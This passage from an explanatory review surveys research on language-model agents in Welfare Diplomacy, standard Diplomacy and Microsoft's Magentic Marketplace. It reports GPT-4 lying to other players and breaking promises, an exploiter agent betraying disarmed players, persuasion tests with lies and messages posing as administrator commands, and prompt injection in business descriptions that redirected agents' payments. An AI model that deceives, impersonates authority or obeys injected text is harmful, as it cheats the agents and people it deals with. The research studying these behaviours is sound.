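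This takes time, which is why the theorem excludes *k* = *T* − 2. Suppose a player keeps its unit and builds a second one in the Winter of year *k*. With two centres and two units, it earns nothing that year. In year *k* + 1, it can take two more centres and disband one unit, for 3 points. The others rebuild that Winter, but they can't always reduce it below four centres in year *k* + 2, so it can disband its last unit and earn 4. The table shows the results of similar attempts at different points in a ten-year game.

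| Year of disarmament | Deviator's points from that year on | Points for disarming as agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 8 | 0 + 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| 7 | 0 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 |

If the players disarm in year 9, the deviator can disband both units after its attack, but it only breaks even. If they disarm in year 8, it gains a point. If they disarm in year 7, the others have one more year to take all its centres, and it loses a point. According to the appendix, none of the deviator's other options leaves it better off when *k* is not *T* − 2. The analysis there is for six players, on the grounds that a seventh or eighth would only add punishers. Smaller groups might also sustain early disarmament, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

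One weakness of the threat is that punishers lose a point a year for each unit they build. If the others can punish the cheater without its help, a player would do better to stay disarmed. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria may not be subgame-perfect, meaning that players might not want to carry out the plan after somebody has cheated. A Nash equilibrium doesn't require them to want this, because as long as everyone believes the threat, nobody cheats and nobody has to carry it out. But if a player suspects that the others won't rebuild, early disarmament stops being safe.

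The punishment doesn't have to be permanent. Mukobi and colleagues point out that, under the plan in which everyone waits until the final Winter, the other players could give the deviator another chance and return to the earlier peace. This would lead to higher Nash welfare, but the players would have to rebuild trust.

"Welfare Diplomacy: Benchmarking Language Model Cooperation" also suggests comparing groups of agents by how good an equilibrium they reach, since better equilibria require more cooperative ability. The comparison works only if the agents would punish a deviator, because six agents that never retaliate could earn the same 20 points each.

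### Two players and one neutral centre

The second theorem concerns a board with seven players and only six neutral centres. Two players, A and B, have homes next to the same centre. In one equilibrium, B takes the shared centre, everyone disarms in the first Winter, and the group punishes anyone who deviates. In the other, A takes it. Whichever of the two gets the centre earns 2 points a year, and the other earns 1. Both equilibria are Pareto-efficient, though the proof excludes three-year games.

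If A and B each stick to one choice for a ten-year game, their payoffs, with A's first, are these:

| | B claims the centre | B leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims the centre** | 1, 1 | 20, 10 |
| **A leaves it** | 10, 20 | 10, 10 |

When both claim the centre, their units block each other every turn. Each player has one centre and one unit, so it earns nothing until it disbands its unit in the last Winter. This is much worse for A than giving in, but A would still prefer B to give in.

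A and B could try to share the centre, with B holding it for the first five years and A for the other five. A would have to build a unit in the Winter of year 5 to claim it, which lowers its score by a point, so A would earn 14 and B would earn 15. That is much more equal than 10 and 20, and the total is one point lower. However, B would already have had its five years by then and might refuse to hand the centre over. Transferring 5 points from B to A would give them 15 each without any further moves. Mukobi and colleagues considered letting players trade Welfare Points but decided against it.

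They expect similar disputes on the full map, for example between Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey over Serbia, Romania, Bulgaria and Greece. Some conflict is likely because 34 centres don't divide equally among seven players. In their benchmark, Italy is the one player without a fifth centre and scores 10 fewer points over ten years as a result. A real player in Italy's position might well object.

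### From the toy board to the full map

Both theorems apply only to the toy boards. Mukobi and colleagues conjecture that the full game has similar equilibria, but it might not, for several reasons.

On the toy board, all the neutral centres border one another, so every player can quickly reach a deviator. On the real map, Turkey is far from England and could do little about an English attack on France. England's neighbours would have to punish it, and one of them, France, would already be weakened by the attack.

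Powers on the full map can also rearm faster. A player in the toy game has one home centre and can build only one unit per Winter, and the proof shows that rebuilding after everyone has disarmed never benefits a player. Germany has three home centres. Suppose it has five centres in total and no units, in a game that ends in 1910. If it builds three armies in the Winter of 1908, it earns 2 points that year instead of 5. If the armies take three undefended centres in 1909 and Germany then disbands them, it earns 8 points that year. The other powers can rebuild that Winter, but they would have to retake three centres in 1910 just to hold Germany to the 15 points it would have earned over the three years by staying peaceful.

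A known final year makes such an attack easier to time, and each model's prompt includes the number of years left. An attack is most tempting a year or two before the end, when there is still time to capture centres but not enough time for the others to organise a response. By the last Winter, everyone can safely disband, because nobody can attack after the last Fall turn. In the repeated swap of goods between A and B, by contrast, a player gains by cheating in the very last round. Hiding the final year in Welfare Diplomacy would make it harder to identify the best time to attack.

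The theorems also cover only one deviator at a time. Two players can support each other's attacks, so a pair could push a third player's unit out of its centre even while everyone is still armed. Players may also fail to find the good equilibria, even though they are proven to exist. On the toy board, waiting until the last Winter is also an equilibrium, and players who settle on it earn little more than half of what they could.

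Before running their experiments, Mukobi and colleagues asked members of online Diplomacy communities how they thought people would play. The respondents expected more cooperation than in the standard game, including agreements to share centres and disarm, but thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would reach an early agreement and stick to it. They predicted an arms build-up at the start, some disarmament in the middle and heavy disbanding near the end, and thought late betrayals were still likely. Some pointed out that a power could reach a defensive line that a few units can hold indefinitely, disband the rest and collect points without trusting anyone.

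This is weak evidence against the hope that skilled play would consist mainly of cooperating with everyone, because none of the respondents had played Welfare Diplomacy. The game has no established community of skilled human players, so there is no record of expert games to check either view against.

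## How language models play Diplomacy

In 2022, Meta's Cicero became the first AI system to reach human-level play in Diplomacy with negotiation. It combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a planning algorithm and needed extensive training on records of human games. Duffy and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributes its success mainly to strategy and less to its messages. Meta's systems could surprise experts. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the professional player Zijlstra recalls that Diplodocus, Meta's system for Diplomacy without messages, played Germany as a naval power early in the game, although Germany traditionally relies on armies.

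There were no human games of Welfare Diplomacy to train on, so Mukobi and colleagues gave general-purpose models the rules in a prompt and let them play without further training.

### What the agents read and write

Each time a model acts, it receives two prompts. The first contains the rules, the model's role as an expert player of one of the powers, and the format for its answer. The second describes the game so far, including messages, recent orders, the board, the places each unit can reach, and every player's count of centres, units and points.

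A turn has three rounds of messages. In each round, the model may write up to 500 words of private reasoning before it writes its orders and messages. It can send messages to single players or to everyone. Only the orders from the last round take effect. Afterwards, the model summarizes the turn's messages in under 150 words, and this summary replaces them in later prompts.

Later prompts don't include the model's private reasoning. If a model playing France decides to watch Germany's fleet, it has no record of that decision on the next turn unless it also mentioned the decision in a message. The harness may therefore cause some of the agents' failures to follow through on their plans.

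The instructions also ask the model to be realistic and avoid "useless platitudes", but this has limited success. In an example from Fall 1903 in the appendix, Italy and Turkey send everyone nearly identical messages about their shared commitment to peace. Six centres are still neutral. France could take Spain and Portugal that turn and, if it kept them, gain 16 points over the eight remaining Winters. Instead it announces that its army will stay in Marseilles and its fleet will sail to the North Atlantic. After two years, the seven players have 26 points between them. The programmed players from the previous section, who split up the neutral centres and disarm in the first year, would have 68.

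### Welfare in self-play

Mukobi and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4, an earlier form of GPT-4 without chat training, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. In each game, one model played all seven powers for ten in-game years. They ran five games per condition.

The researchers scored the games by root Nash welfare, using each player's points per year. Six of the programmed players earn 5 points a year and Italy earns 4, so their score is the seventh root of 5⁶ × 4, or about 4.84, which is the upper bound. For a lower comparison, the researchers used players that choose randomly among the possible actions.

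GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 both beat the random players, but many of the agents did no better than random or did worse. This seems inconsistent with the paper's claim, in its introduction, that most of the agents attain high welfare. Even the better models captured fewer centres than the programmed players, so they would have fallen short of the upper bound even if they had disbanded every unit.

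A very low score doesn't necessarily mean the whole map was at war, because the score falls to zero if even one power ends with no points.

Poor formatting probably doesn't explain most of the low scores, because most models did well on the researchers' "basic proficiency" score, which averages the share of answers in the correct format, the share of valid orders and the share of centres that any player owned. But a model can give valid orders for ten years without a sensible plan. Llama 2, for example, captured no additional centres and then seemed to alternate between disbanding many units and building them again.

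In all five games that the researchers read closely, GPT-4's players took neutral centres, soon began to disband units and never rearmed. They hardly ever entered another player's territory, and they formed no alliances. They also gave in easily. In one game, Austria told Turkey that it would take Serbia and Bulgaria, Turkey replied that it also wanted Bulgaria, and Austria let Turkey have it. Welfare Diplomacy is supposed to include bargaining problems, but players who concede this quickly avoid them, so the scores are weak evidence of how GPT-4 would handle a partner who insisted.

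Welfare was higher when players communicated more. Cooperation was significantly worse without messages and tended to improve with more message rounds. Basic proficiency stayed about the same, which suggests that the messages helped with cooperation specifically.

The researchers also varied 11 elements of the prompt, mostly with Claude Instant because it was cheaper. One variation renamed Welfare Points "Oppression Points" and described them as investment in controlling one's citizens. This is a good test of whether the word "welfare" makes models peaceful, but Claude Instant was the weakest player, and none of the variations raised it to the level of the random players. When the researchers tried some of the variations on Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, welfare stayed the same or fell. The renaming test would be worth repeating with a model that plays well, because the wording of the stories in GT-HarmBench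 had a very large effect on newer models.

### One attacker among peaceful players

To find out whether the peace would survive an attack, Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that plays in three stages:

1. It starts as an ordinary GPT-4 agent and cooperates.
2. Once the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or three years have passed, it switches to a strategy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on standard Diplomacy without messages. It then captures as many centres as it can.
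3. When it has captured more than ten centres, or two years remain, it becomes a GPT-4 agent again, disbands its units and collects points.

Suppose the exploiter has five centres and no units, so it earns 5 points a year. If it spends two years fully armed, it gives up 10 points. If it then has eleven centres and disarms, it earns 11 points a year, 6 more than before, and recovers the loss within two years. The attack can therefore raise the exploiter's total score even if it disarms only two years before the end, as long as nobody takes the centres back.

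A single exploiter profited at the other players' expense. Pairs of exploiters scored lower because they had to share what they captured and had no way to coordinate their attacks. The researchers chose pairs that don't border each other, such as England and Turkey, because they expected neighbours to get in each other's way.

The exploiter does much worse against copies of itself. When all seven powers were exploiters, they began to disarm as GPT-4 does, then rearmed and fought over the whole board. Welfare was lower than in GPT-4's ordinary games. As in any social dilemma, exploitation works only while most of the other powers are peaceful.

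The comparison between models is flawed because the exploiter always uses GPT-4 for its peaceful stages, whatever model controls the other players. When the others are Claude Instant, the score compares a player that is partly GPT-4 with Claude Instant's own results in self-play. Some of the gain may come from replacing a weak player with a stronger one rather than from the betrayal. GPT-4's exploitability score doesn't have this problem.

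The paper describes two games in which the exploiters did especially well against GPT-4. In the first, the exploiter was Germany, which had captured one of England's home centres by the spring of 1905. England, which had no units left, wrote in its private reasoning that it was heartening to see Germany and the others upholding their non-aggression pacts. France had one unit and Germany had just built three, but France hoped that Germany would keep its commitment to peace and sent it a friendly message. That winter, Austria wrote that it was worried about Germany's aggression, but still disbanded its last unit.

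In the second game, France and Russia were the exploiters. Germany recognised their moves as aggressive but left Munich empty, assuming that its alliances would protect it, and never organised a defence with its allies. Austria disbanded a fleet just after losing Budapest to Russia and urged everyone else to disarm too. A year later, Russia took all of Turkey's centres, and Turkey wrote that its strategy of disbanding units had been successful.

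England didn't recognise an attack that was obvious from the board, while Austria and Germany each recognised one but did nothing effective about it. Better memory might have helped Germany, because its later prompts didn't include its plan to rely on its allies. It wouldn't have helped Austria, which noticed the threat and decided to disarm in the same piece of reasoning.

The previous section's theorem about early disarmament depends on players rebuilding their armies and punishing whoever cheats. GPT-4's players never rearmed in the self-play games, and in these two games they didn't punish the attackers. So their peaceful games look like the good equilibria on the toy board but lack the threat that makes those equilibria stable.

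These two games are extreme cases, and the attacker was unusually strong. Prompted language models were much weaker attackers, so a group of GPT-4 agents in 2023 might have been fairly safe from one another but still easy for specialised software to exploit.

### Captured centres as a measure of conflict

Mukobi and colleagues also found that agents captured one another's centres far more often in standard Diplomacy than in Welfare Diplomacy. The researchers treat captures as a rough measure of skills that undermine cooperation, and take the result as evidence that Welfare Diplomacy encourages such behaviour less.

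The result is unsurprising, since a player wins standard Diplomacy by capturing centres. Only the Welfare Diplomacy agents read about Welfare Points and the benefits of disarming in their prompt, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of that advice.

Captures are a poor measure of cooperation in other ways. If Germany takes a centre from France and France takes it back, that counts as two captures, although the second enforces the peace. Handing over a centre as part of a deal also adds to the count, though the researchers saw no sign of this. Seven players who keep all their armies and never move would have no captures but would earn hardly any points.

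In the standard game, GPT-4 planned attacks with allies and sometimes lied in its messages. In one game, Russia asked Austria to keep Galicia free of armies. Austria replied that it was moving its army out, but also ordered a second army in. In another, Germany attacked a French fleet in Brest with England's help and described the move as defensive. Since GPT-4 could deceive other players, its honesty in Welfare Diplomacy came from the rules, the prompt or both. Even in the standard game, it fought much less than human players typically do.

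All these scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023. A limited search found no rerun of Welfare Diplomacy with models from 2025 or 2026, and cost is one obstacle to doing one. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 tended to outscore the smaller models, but cost also kept the researchers from testing whether larger models cooperate better in general.

### A cheaper harness for the standard game

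Duffy and colleagues published their harness for standard Diplomacy in 2025, and the paper later appeared at AAAI, a major AI conference. Models with 24 billion parameters, small by current standards, can finish a game for about $1.

Much of the work went into describing the board in text. For an army in Venice, for example, the harness lists every legal move, the neighbouring territories and their owners, the nearest foreign units, the nearest centres that Italy doesn't own, and the shortest route to each. Each model also keeps a private diary and rates its relationship with every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. Both are included in its later prompts, so they can preserve a suspicion that an agent in Welfare Diplomacy would have lost.

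When the researchers removed past orders from the prompt for writing new ones, the model made fewer mistakes, apparently because it had been imitating its earlier orders. Repeating the list of possible moves in a short summary also helped.

In the main test, the model under evaluation plays France in 20 games, and Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, plays the other six powers. Games end by 1925. The score is

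game score = years survived + centres at the end + years remaining after a win.

The published scores imply that years are counted from 1900. If France survives to 1925 with ten centres, it scores 25 + 10 = 35. If it wins in 1920 with 18 centres, it scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

According to the paper, this benchmark includes 13 models, but the table in the preprint by Duffy and colleagues gives scores for only 12. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4. The margins of error for the top models are around 3 points, so their order is uncertain. The correlation between scores and public chatbot ratings was 0.65.

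These scores reward a model for gaining territory and surviving, but not for improving the other players' welfare. Every centre that France gains beyond the neutral ones comes from another player, so a high score means that the model conquered a lot of territory from six weaker opponents.

Prompts that encouraged aggression greatly improved the models' play. With the original prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay where they were 58.9% of the time. Three increasingly forceful prompts, the last of which described the units as "conquistadors, not castle guards", reduced this to 24.1%. With that last prompt, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. The passivity of these models in the standard game was therefore partly due to the prompt. The same may be true of GPT-4's passivity in Welfare Diplomacy, though nobody appears to have tried a comparable prompt there.

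Negotiation may also have hurt o3's results. In games without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by a statistically significant 3.1 points. With messages, the difference was only 0.65 points and could easily be due to chance. Other players remained friendly towards o3 even when it had a large army, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that this made o3 less likely to attack them. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because they didn't test whether the two gaps differ, and with 20 games per model the real gap with messages could be well above 0.65. If they are right, the same restraint might raise everyone's score in Welfare Diplomacy, even though it lowers a model's own score in standard Diplomacy.

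### Replaying a single turn

Complete games vary so much that an experiment needs many of them. Duffy and colleagues instead save one important moment and replay it 30 to 120 times under different conditions. This uses about one eightieth of the tokens that the same number of full games would, and 120 replays can cost less than $10.

The researchers used this method to test persuasion. At the start of the replayed turn, in 1920, every other power regards Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey has one turn of negotiation to improve its standing. They told the model playing Turkey to use one of six approaches: reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a message posing as a mandatory command from an administrator. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. An attempt succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

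The fake command succeeded 31% of the time and lies 11%. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which had very little effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models, while GPT-4.1-mini had no success without the fake command. These results are worrying for any market where agents read one another's messages, though only one small model received the messages and stronger ones may resist better. The experiment also measures ratings rather than behaviour, and a power might call Turkey neutral and still attack it on the same turn.

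Replays would suit Welfare Diplomacy. Researchers could save the game at the Winter turn after an exploiter's first capture, replay it from there, and count how often the other players rearm. They could then add a diary or remove the advice about disarming to learn which change makes the players defend themselves. They would still need full games to find out whether a better defence also raises welfare, because armies reduce the points a player earns.

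### Promises and betrayals

Duffy and colleagues also checked whether models kept their promises. They took eight games for each of four models and used one copy of GPT-4o to identify the promises France made and a second copy to compare each promise with France's next orders. The table shows how often the models broke each kind of promise.

| Model | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To join an attack | To support a unit |
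|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 the largest, 51.2%. Part of this difference comes from the kinds of promises they made. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's were promises to join an attack, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. But Kimi-K2 also broke a larger share of its promises in every category.

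All four models broke promises of active help far more often than promises to leave others alone. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models had some sense of how much each promise would limit their strategic options, and broke the most limiting ones. A simpler explanation is that a model can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, which these models often did. To keep a promise of support, it has to write a correct support order, and the models often got these wrong. The game rejected 6% to 14% of all orders, depending on the model. Since the second judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, some of the apparent betrayals must be mistakes.

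The judges were only moderately reliable. On a sample of 50 messages, three copies of GPT-4o agreed 84% of the time. After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Copies of the same model may also share the same errors, and the researchers don't report a comparison with human judges. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) also uses a language model as a judge, but it classifies the tactics in each message and examines how those tactics relate to success in the game.

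Some evidence on newer models comes from a different game, *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game in which players can message each other but promises aren't binding. GPT-5.5 performed best and was undefeated, though it played only seven matches. Near the end of a match, 28% of losing players' messages contained threats they couldn't carry out. Players announced only 14% of the silos they built, compared with 41% of their tank production. They may have been hiding their most important weapon, or may have forgotten to mention it. As in Duffy and colleagues' promise data, the behaviour looks strategic, but researchers would need evidence of what the model was trying to do before calling it deception.

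## Search, negotiation and payment in Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe an environment they built at Microsoft to study markets in which many agents search, talk and trade at once. The software completes a payment as soon as a customer's agent accepts an offer, whereas a Diplomacy player can promise to disarm and then attack. The agent's difficulties come before the payment, when it has to find a suitable business among many, ask it the right questions and judge its price.

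### One purchase from registration to payment

At the start, a customer's agent doesn't know which businesses can fill its request or what they charge, and a business's agent doesn't know the customer's budget or preferences. The agents communicate through a central server with three endpoints, which are addresses where their software sends requests. One registers agents, one lists the available actions, and one carries out those actions.

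In one of the sample records, a customer called Alice Babel wants a crispy flautas plate from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her purchase could go like this:

1. Each restaurant's agent registers a name and a short description.
2. Alice's agent asks the server which actions it can take.
3. It searches for flautas and receives a list of restaurant names and descriptions.
4. It sends messages to some of the restaurants to ask about prices, seating and music.
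5. It fetches the replies. Some are plain text, and others are order proposals that list items, quantities and prices.
6. It pays by naming the proposal it accepts.

Agents can take five actions: search, send a text message, send an order proposal, send a payment, and receive messages. Only customers' agents can search and pay, and only businesses' agents can make proposals. An agent sees replies only when it fetches its messages. If Alice's agent checks once, finds a single proposal and pays, it never learns what the other restaurants would have offered.

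Agents look up the available actions while the market is running, so researchers can add new ones, such as refunds or reviews, without rewriting the agents. The tested version had neither refunds nor reviews, so a customer who bought the wrong meal couldn't return it or warn anyone.

The customers and businesses are all synthetic. Bansal and colleagues generated one market of Mexican restaurants and another of contractors, who sell services and have attributes such as a background-checked crew. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities. For each customer, the generator creates several businesses that sell those items and others, draws their prices independently, and gives only some of them the right amenities. The small market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the medium one has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

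### What the customer gains

A purchase satisfies a customer only if it includes every requested item and amenity. The utility of transaction *j* for customer *i* is

*Uᵢⱼ* = *Vᵢ* × *Fᵢⱼ* − *Pⱼ*,

where *Vᵢ* is the value in dollars of having the request met, *Fᵢⱼ* is 1 if the purchase fits the request and 0 if it doesn't, and *Pⱼ* is the price. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price of the requested items. A customer who pays exactly the average price then gains as much as the business receives.

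Suppose the average price is $20, so the value is $40. The table shows three offers and the seller's profit on each, assuming each order costs the seller $12 to supply.

| Offer | Customer's utility | Seller's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits, $18 | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| Fits, $24 | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Doesn't fit, $15 | −15 | 3 | −12 |

A customer who pays $24 instead of $18 transfers an extra $6 to the seller without changing total surplus. Buying the unsuitable meal reduces total surplus, because the seller spends $12 on something worth nothing to the customer. It also leaves the customer worse off than buying nothing, which has a utility of zero.

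The main score is consumer welfare, the sum of the customers' utilities over all completed purchases. Both overpaying and buying the wrong thing lower this score, but only buying the wrong thing reduces total surplus. Researchers can't calculate total surplus from the business records, because they include prices but not costs. Collusion between sellers would lower consumer welfare even if every customer still bought a suitable meal and total surplus didn't change.

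Consumer welfare counts only the customers' gains, whereas the score in Welfare Diplomacy covers all seven players. A customer's agent has instructions to meet every requirement at the lowest price. If it succeeds, it has served the customer, but the seller may have gained very little. Bansal and colleagues attribute the welfare losses in their market to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives, so the score mostly reflects the agents' ability.

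The factor of two, which the researchers chose, also affects the percentage losses in consumer welfare. If the value in the example were 1.5 times the average price, or $30, the two suitable offers would yield gains of $12 and $6. Paying $24 instead of $18 would then cost the customer half of the possible gain, compared with 27% when the value is $40. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), a study of AI buyers in a synthetic market with two sellers, notes a limitation of its own design that also applies here. Known valuations make welfare easy to calculate, but the investigator chose them and didn't observe what anybody was willing to pay.

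### Lexical and perfect search

Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with four simple rules for choosing among businesses that sell the requested items. The first picks at random, the second picks the cheapest without checking amenities, and the third picks at random from the businesses that have the right amenities. The fourth, the optimal rule, picks the cheapest business that has the right amenities, which gives the highest possible consumer welfare.

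The agents shopped under two conditions. With lexical search, an agent writes its own query, receives pages of ten results based on menu items, and decides which businesses to contact. With perfect search, it starts with the three businesses that match its request best, so it only has to question them and compare their offers. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. They also beat the rule that ignores prices and picks a suitable business at random. This shows that they could gather information from a few sellers and use it well. But perfect search gives an agent the three best candidates, which removes much of the difficulty of shopping among 300 businesses.

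With lexical search, the proprietary models beat the random rule and the cheapest rule but did worse than the rule that picks at random from suitable businesses. This is partly because the formula makes a purchase worthless if an amenity is missing, so knowing about amenities matters more than finding a low price.

Open-weight models had mixed results. GPT-OSS-20b, a fairly small model from OpenAI, beat GPT-4o under both conditions in the restaurant market. Qwen3-14b did badly everywhere. In the seven runs the researchers read, it sometimes stopped before paying, criticised its own actions while carrying them out, or kept buying without clear criteria. Its low score is weak evidence of how it would negotiate, because it often failed to complete a sensible purchase.

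### More search results, worse purchases

Consumer welfare fell when Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the medium restaurant market, even though an agent can read a hundred listings faster than a person can read five. The drop was 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its loss might be smaller at a higher setting.

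A companion article, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, gives approximate welfare totals and the average number of messages that agents sent per customer. The optimal welfare total was about 2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | Over 110 |
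| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 | About 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |

The figure of 1,100 for GPT-5 comes from the description of Microsoft's chart. The article's text gives 1,400, but that would be a fall of only 30% from 2,000, so the chart agrees better with the paper.

GPT-4o had the lowest welfare of the five models with 3 search results and the second highest with 100, so a ranking based on short lists would be a poor guide to choosing an agent for a large market. Contacting more businesses didn't prevent welfare losses. Gemini sent far more messages than any other model and still lost about a fifth of its welfare.

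Bansal and colleagues call this a paradox of choice, after the idea that people can choose worse when they have more options. The comparison is a bit misleading, because most of the additional results were probably not real options. The market contains three businesses per customer, and the generator built each customer's candidates around that customer's order, so most businesses in a list of 100 are unlikely to fill a given order. According to Microsoft, Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. The experiment is better evidence that irrelevant results distract agents than that a wide choice of good restaurants would distract them.

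The researchers suspect that when an agent contacts unsuitable businesses, the replies fill its context, the text the model takes into account, with useless information. They also suspect that the earliest proposals are then more likely to be bad, which is a problem if the agent tends to accept whatever arrives first. If they are right, much of the loss comes from how this market delivers proposals, and a different design could reduce it. They didn't test this explanation separately. One possible test is to repeat the experiment but withhold all proposals until every business has replied.

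### A strong preference for the first proposal

In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues recorded whether customers' agents accepted the first, second or third proposal to arrive. Agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions.

The paper's abstract describes this as a 10-to-30-fold advantage for response speed over quality, but that range doesn't cover every model. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of only 4.5. The reported acceptance rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests samples of only about 15 purchases per model and market. GPT-4.1's ratio would then be nine purchases against two, and one more or one fewer acceptance of the third proposal would change it a lot. The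 preference itself is much more certain than its size. If an agent picks the first proposal 15 times out of 15, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate has a lower bound of 78%.

It is less clear whether the proposals in the test differed in quality. The researchers tested whether agents favour businesses at the top of the search results by changing only the positions of three identical businesses. They appear to have used the same businesses to study the order of proposals. If so, an agent that accepted the first proposal lost nothing, since the others were no better. The test would show that agents don't wait, but not that they would turn down a better offer that came later. A stronger test would make the third proposal $6 cheaper and count how many agents wait for it.

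If agents ignore later offers even when those are better, businesses will have reason to invest in answering quickly and little reason to cut prices. A marketplace could prevent this by collecting proposals until a deadline and showing them together. The search test suggests this would work for the stronger models, because GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally often from each position in a list. It might not help Qwen3-4B, which picked the third-listed business 57.1% of the time in the restaurant market and 66.7% in the contractor market.

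Training may also help. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent that faced three buyers, all of whom opened with bids of around $10 regardless of what they could afford. Before training, the agent pursued the buyer whose opening bid was slightly higher and captured 1.5% of the available surplus. After reinforcement learning, it quoted its list price of $34.99 to each buyer in turn and sold for $32.50 to the one that raised its bid sharply, capturing 84.7% of the surplus. This is a single example. The score measures the seller's share, so much of the improvement may have come at the buyer's expense.

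Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Magentic Marketplace with models from 2026. The closest evidence on newer buyers comes from *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), which gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels and showed each choice in two orders. Five small, older models picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features to some degree, and more capable models did so more consistently. But the hotels in each choice appeared together, so the study can't show whether current models still accept the first proposal when others may follow.

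PriceBench also covers something that the utility formula in Magentic Marketplace leaves out. In the formula, suitable businesses differ only in price. Hotels that meet a traveller's requirements still differ in quality, and the models disagreed about how much quality is worth. Kireyev estimated how strongly each model's choices responded to review scores and to prices. At a nightly rate of $250, the value a model placed on one additional review point was

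value of one point = (weight on review score / weight on price) × $250.

This came to $107 for GPT-5.4 and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family. On the same set of two-hotel choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at $393. Neither agent was necessarily wrong, because the travellers hadn't said how much they cared about quality. But a user who switches to a cheaper agent may pay a very different amount for hotels.

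### Manipulation through business descriptions

A search in Magentic Marketplace shows the buyer's agent descriptions that the businesses wrote themselves. Bansal and colleagues used this to test several kinds of manipulation: false credentials, invented reviews, frightening claims about competitors, and a weaker and a stronger form of prompt injection, in which an attacker disguises text as instructions to the model.

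Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely resistant to these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly resistant, although the stronger prompt injection affected Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. False credentials and invented reviews also worked on GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B. Microsoft's article is less clear about GPT-4.1, because one caption describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini.

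The researchers tested the resistant models against only a few attacks written in advance, so the results give only a lower bound on an attacker's gain, as do the exploitability scores for Welfare Diplomacy. A dishonest business could revise its text after seeing the results, or register under several false names, a kind of fraud that researchers study in other environments.

Newer seller agents often revise their text. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents selling software tools could edit their product descriptions between rounds. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 77% of its turns, Claude Opus 5 in 98% and Grok 4.6 in nearly all of them. The market also rejected 1,635 of Claude Opus 5's submissions for length. Rewriting a description isn't manipulation in itself, since the seller may be making it more informative. But a test with fixed descriptions leaves out sellers that keep adjusting their text to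 appeal to buyers' agents.

### Agents trading for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a trial with real goods and money. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Agents then traded on their behalf for a week in a Slack channel. Each person had a $100 budget, and nobody could approve or stop a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

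Three other versions of the market ran at the same time, but their deals were never carried out. In the real market and one of the others, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The participants didn't know about this difference, so the researchers could compare how the same people fared with each model.

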